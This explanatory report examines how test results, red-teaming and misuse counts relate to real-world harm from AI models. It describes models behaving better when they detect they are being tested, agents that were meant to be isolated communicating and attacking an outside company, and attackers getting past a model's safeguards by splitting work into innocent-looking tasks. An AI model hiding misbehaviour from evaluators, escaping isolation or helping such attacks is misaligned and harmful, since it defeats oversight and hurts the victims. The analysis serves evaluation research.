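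When a model behaves better because it detects a test, its test results aren't comparable to its behaviour in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it classifies as real and 0.1% of those it classifies as tests. If it detects 80% of tests, it will misbehave in 0.48% of them (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2). If it also mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests, it will misbehave in 1.81% of real tasks, nearly four times the rate measured in tests.

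Suppose further training teaches the model to recognise every test but changes nothing else. The measured rate falls from 0.48% to 0.1%, which looks like a large improvement, but behaviour in use stays the same. Testing the model on tasks copied from real use would be more useful, as would checking whether it behaves worse when it is less likely to identify a task as a test.

Developers also make assumptions about the test environment. In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a security test communicated with one another and attacked an outside company, according to METR's investigation the following month. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new evaluation that the company modelled on this incident. Basing tests on real failures is a good way to make them more realistic, but later models may recognise such a widely publicised incident.

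### From safeguards to prevented misuse

AISI explains that developers need a model of attackers' behaviour to turn red-team results into an estimate of harm. Many companies have published little to justify this step. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' safety frameworks partly on how they analyse risk, which includes explaining why meeting a safeguard threshold would keep the remaining risk acceptable. The median score for this part was 17%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would score 39%.

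The study of novices on computer tasks provides some evidence on how safeguards work in ordinary use. Most participants (89.6%) said they had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from the models despite the safeguards. This result is self-reported, covers models from 2025, and comes from people answering benchmark questions rather than planning an attack. The laboratory trial provides no evidence about safeguards, because its models had no safety filters.

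Developers also report on the misuse they detect. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts that broke its rules. If the company finds 80% of such networks, there were about 50 in total, but if it finds 4%, there were about 1,000. As with near-miss reports, the count can also rise or fall because detection changes, even if the amount of misuse stays the same.

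Developers are also more likely to catch careless attackers than skilled ones, so the cases they detect may not be representative of the most dangerous ones. A developer with two separate ways of finding misuse can at least estimate how much it misses, using a method similar to one ecologists use to count fish. Suppose automatic filters find 60 accounts, outside tips identify 40, and 12 accounts are on both lists. The filters have found 12 of the 40 accounts in the tips, or 30%. If they find 30% of all such accounts, there are about 200 in total, and the developer knows of 88. But if both methods tend to find the same careless people, the true total will be higher than 200.

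Detected cases sometimes reveal a final outcome. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The attackers got past the model's training by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to work for a security company. The case shows that misuse with real victims got past the safeguards, but not how many other attacks the safeguards stopped or how far the group would have got without the model.

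A reported jailbreak is weaker evidence of harm than a successful attack. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the US government forced Anthropic to make Fable 5 unavailable three days after its release because of a reported jailbreak. The jailbreak was a precursor, and the harm that would have followed depends on who would have used it and what else they would have needed.

Another approach is to count harm directly, whoever detects it. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, points to Epoch's data on whether AI's growing ability to carry out cyberattacks is affecting people's lives. Epoch labels the analysis as showing incidents flat since Fable 5. This is reassuring about a sudden wave of attacks, but it is much weaker evidence that safeguards work, because nobody can observe how many incidents there would have been without them. The count could also be flat because defenders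 use AI too, because victims have not discovered recent break-ins, or because attackers need months to make use of a new tool.

Comparing models with different safeguards does not solve this problem if different people use them. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and Mythos is available to organisations that apply through verification programmes. If Mythos users caused less harm, that could be because Anthropic had checked who they were.

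### Where a final outcome has been observed

The table shows which links researchers have measured and what a safety case still has to assume.

| Link | What researchers have measured | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| From benchmark scores to real work | The quality of a few models' work on small sets of tasks | The relation holds for other work and for the next model |
| From an AI system's help to practical success | Completion of laboratory tasks in one randomised trial | The result holds for newer models, other people and a whole project |
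| From better test results to safe behaviour | Improvement on unseen tests and larger models | The model behaves the same way in real use |
| From safeguards to less harm | The effort needed to get past safeguards, and detected misuse | Undetected misuse is limited, and blocked attackers do not succeed another way |

The evidence is strongest where the final outcome is harmless enough to measure directly. Epoch could grade finished work, and the laboratory trial could count how many participants completed a safe version of a procedure. The trial also had a randomised control group.

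The public record of harm contains individual attacks and total counts, but none of the studies here compares harm with and without a safeguard. For catastrophic misuse, that experiment would be unethical, and the events would be too rare to count. A developer could run it for common, less serious misuse, such as fraud, by introducing a new safeguard to randomly chosen accounts first and comparing how many victim complaints are traced to each group. If fraudsters switched to accounts without the safeguard, it would look more effective than it was, so the developer would also have to check whether total complaints fell.
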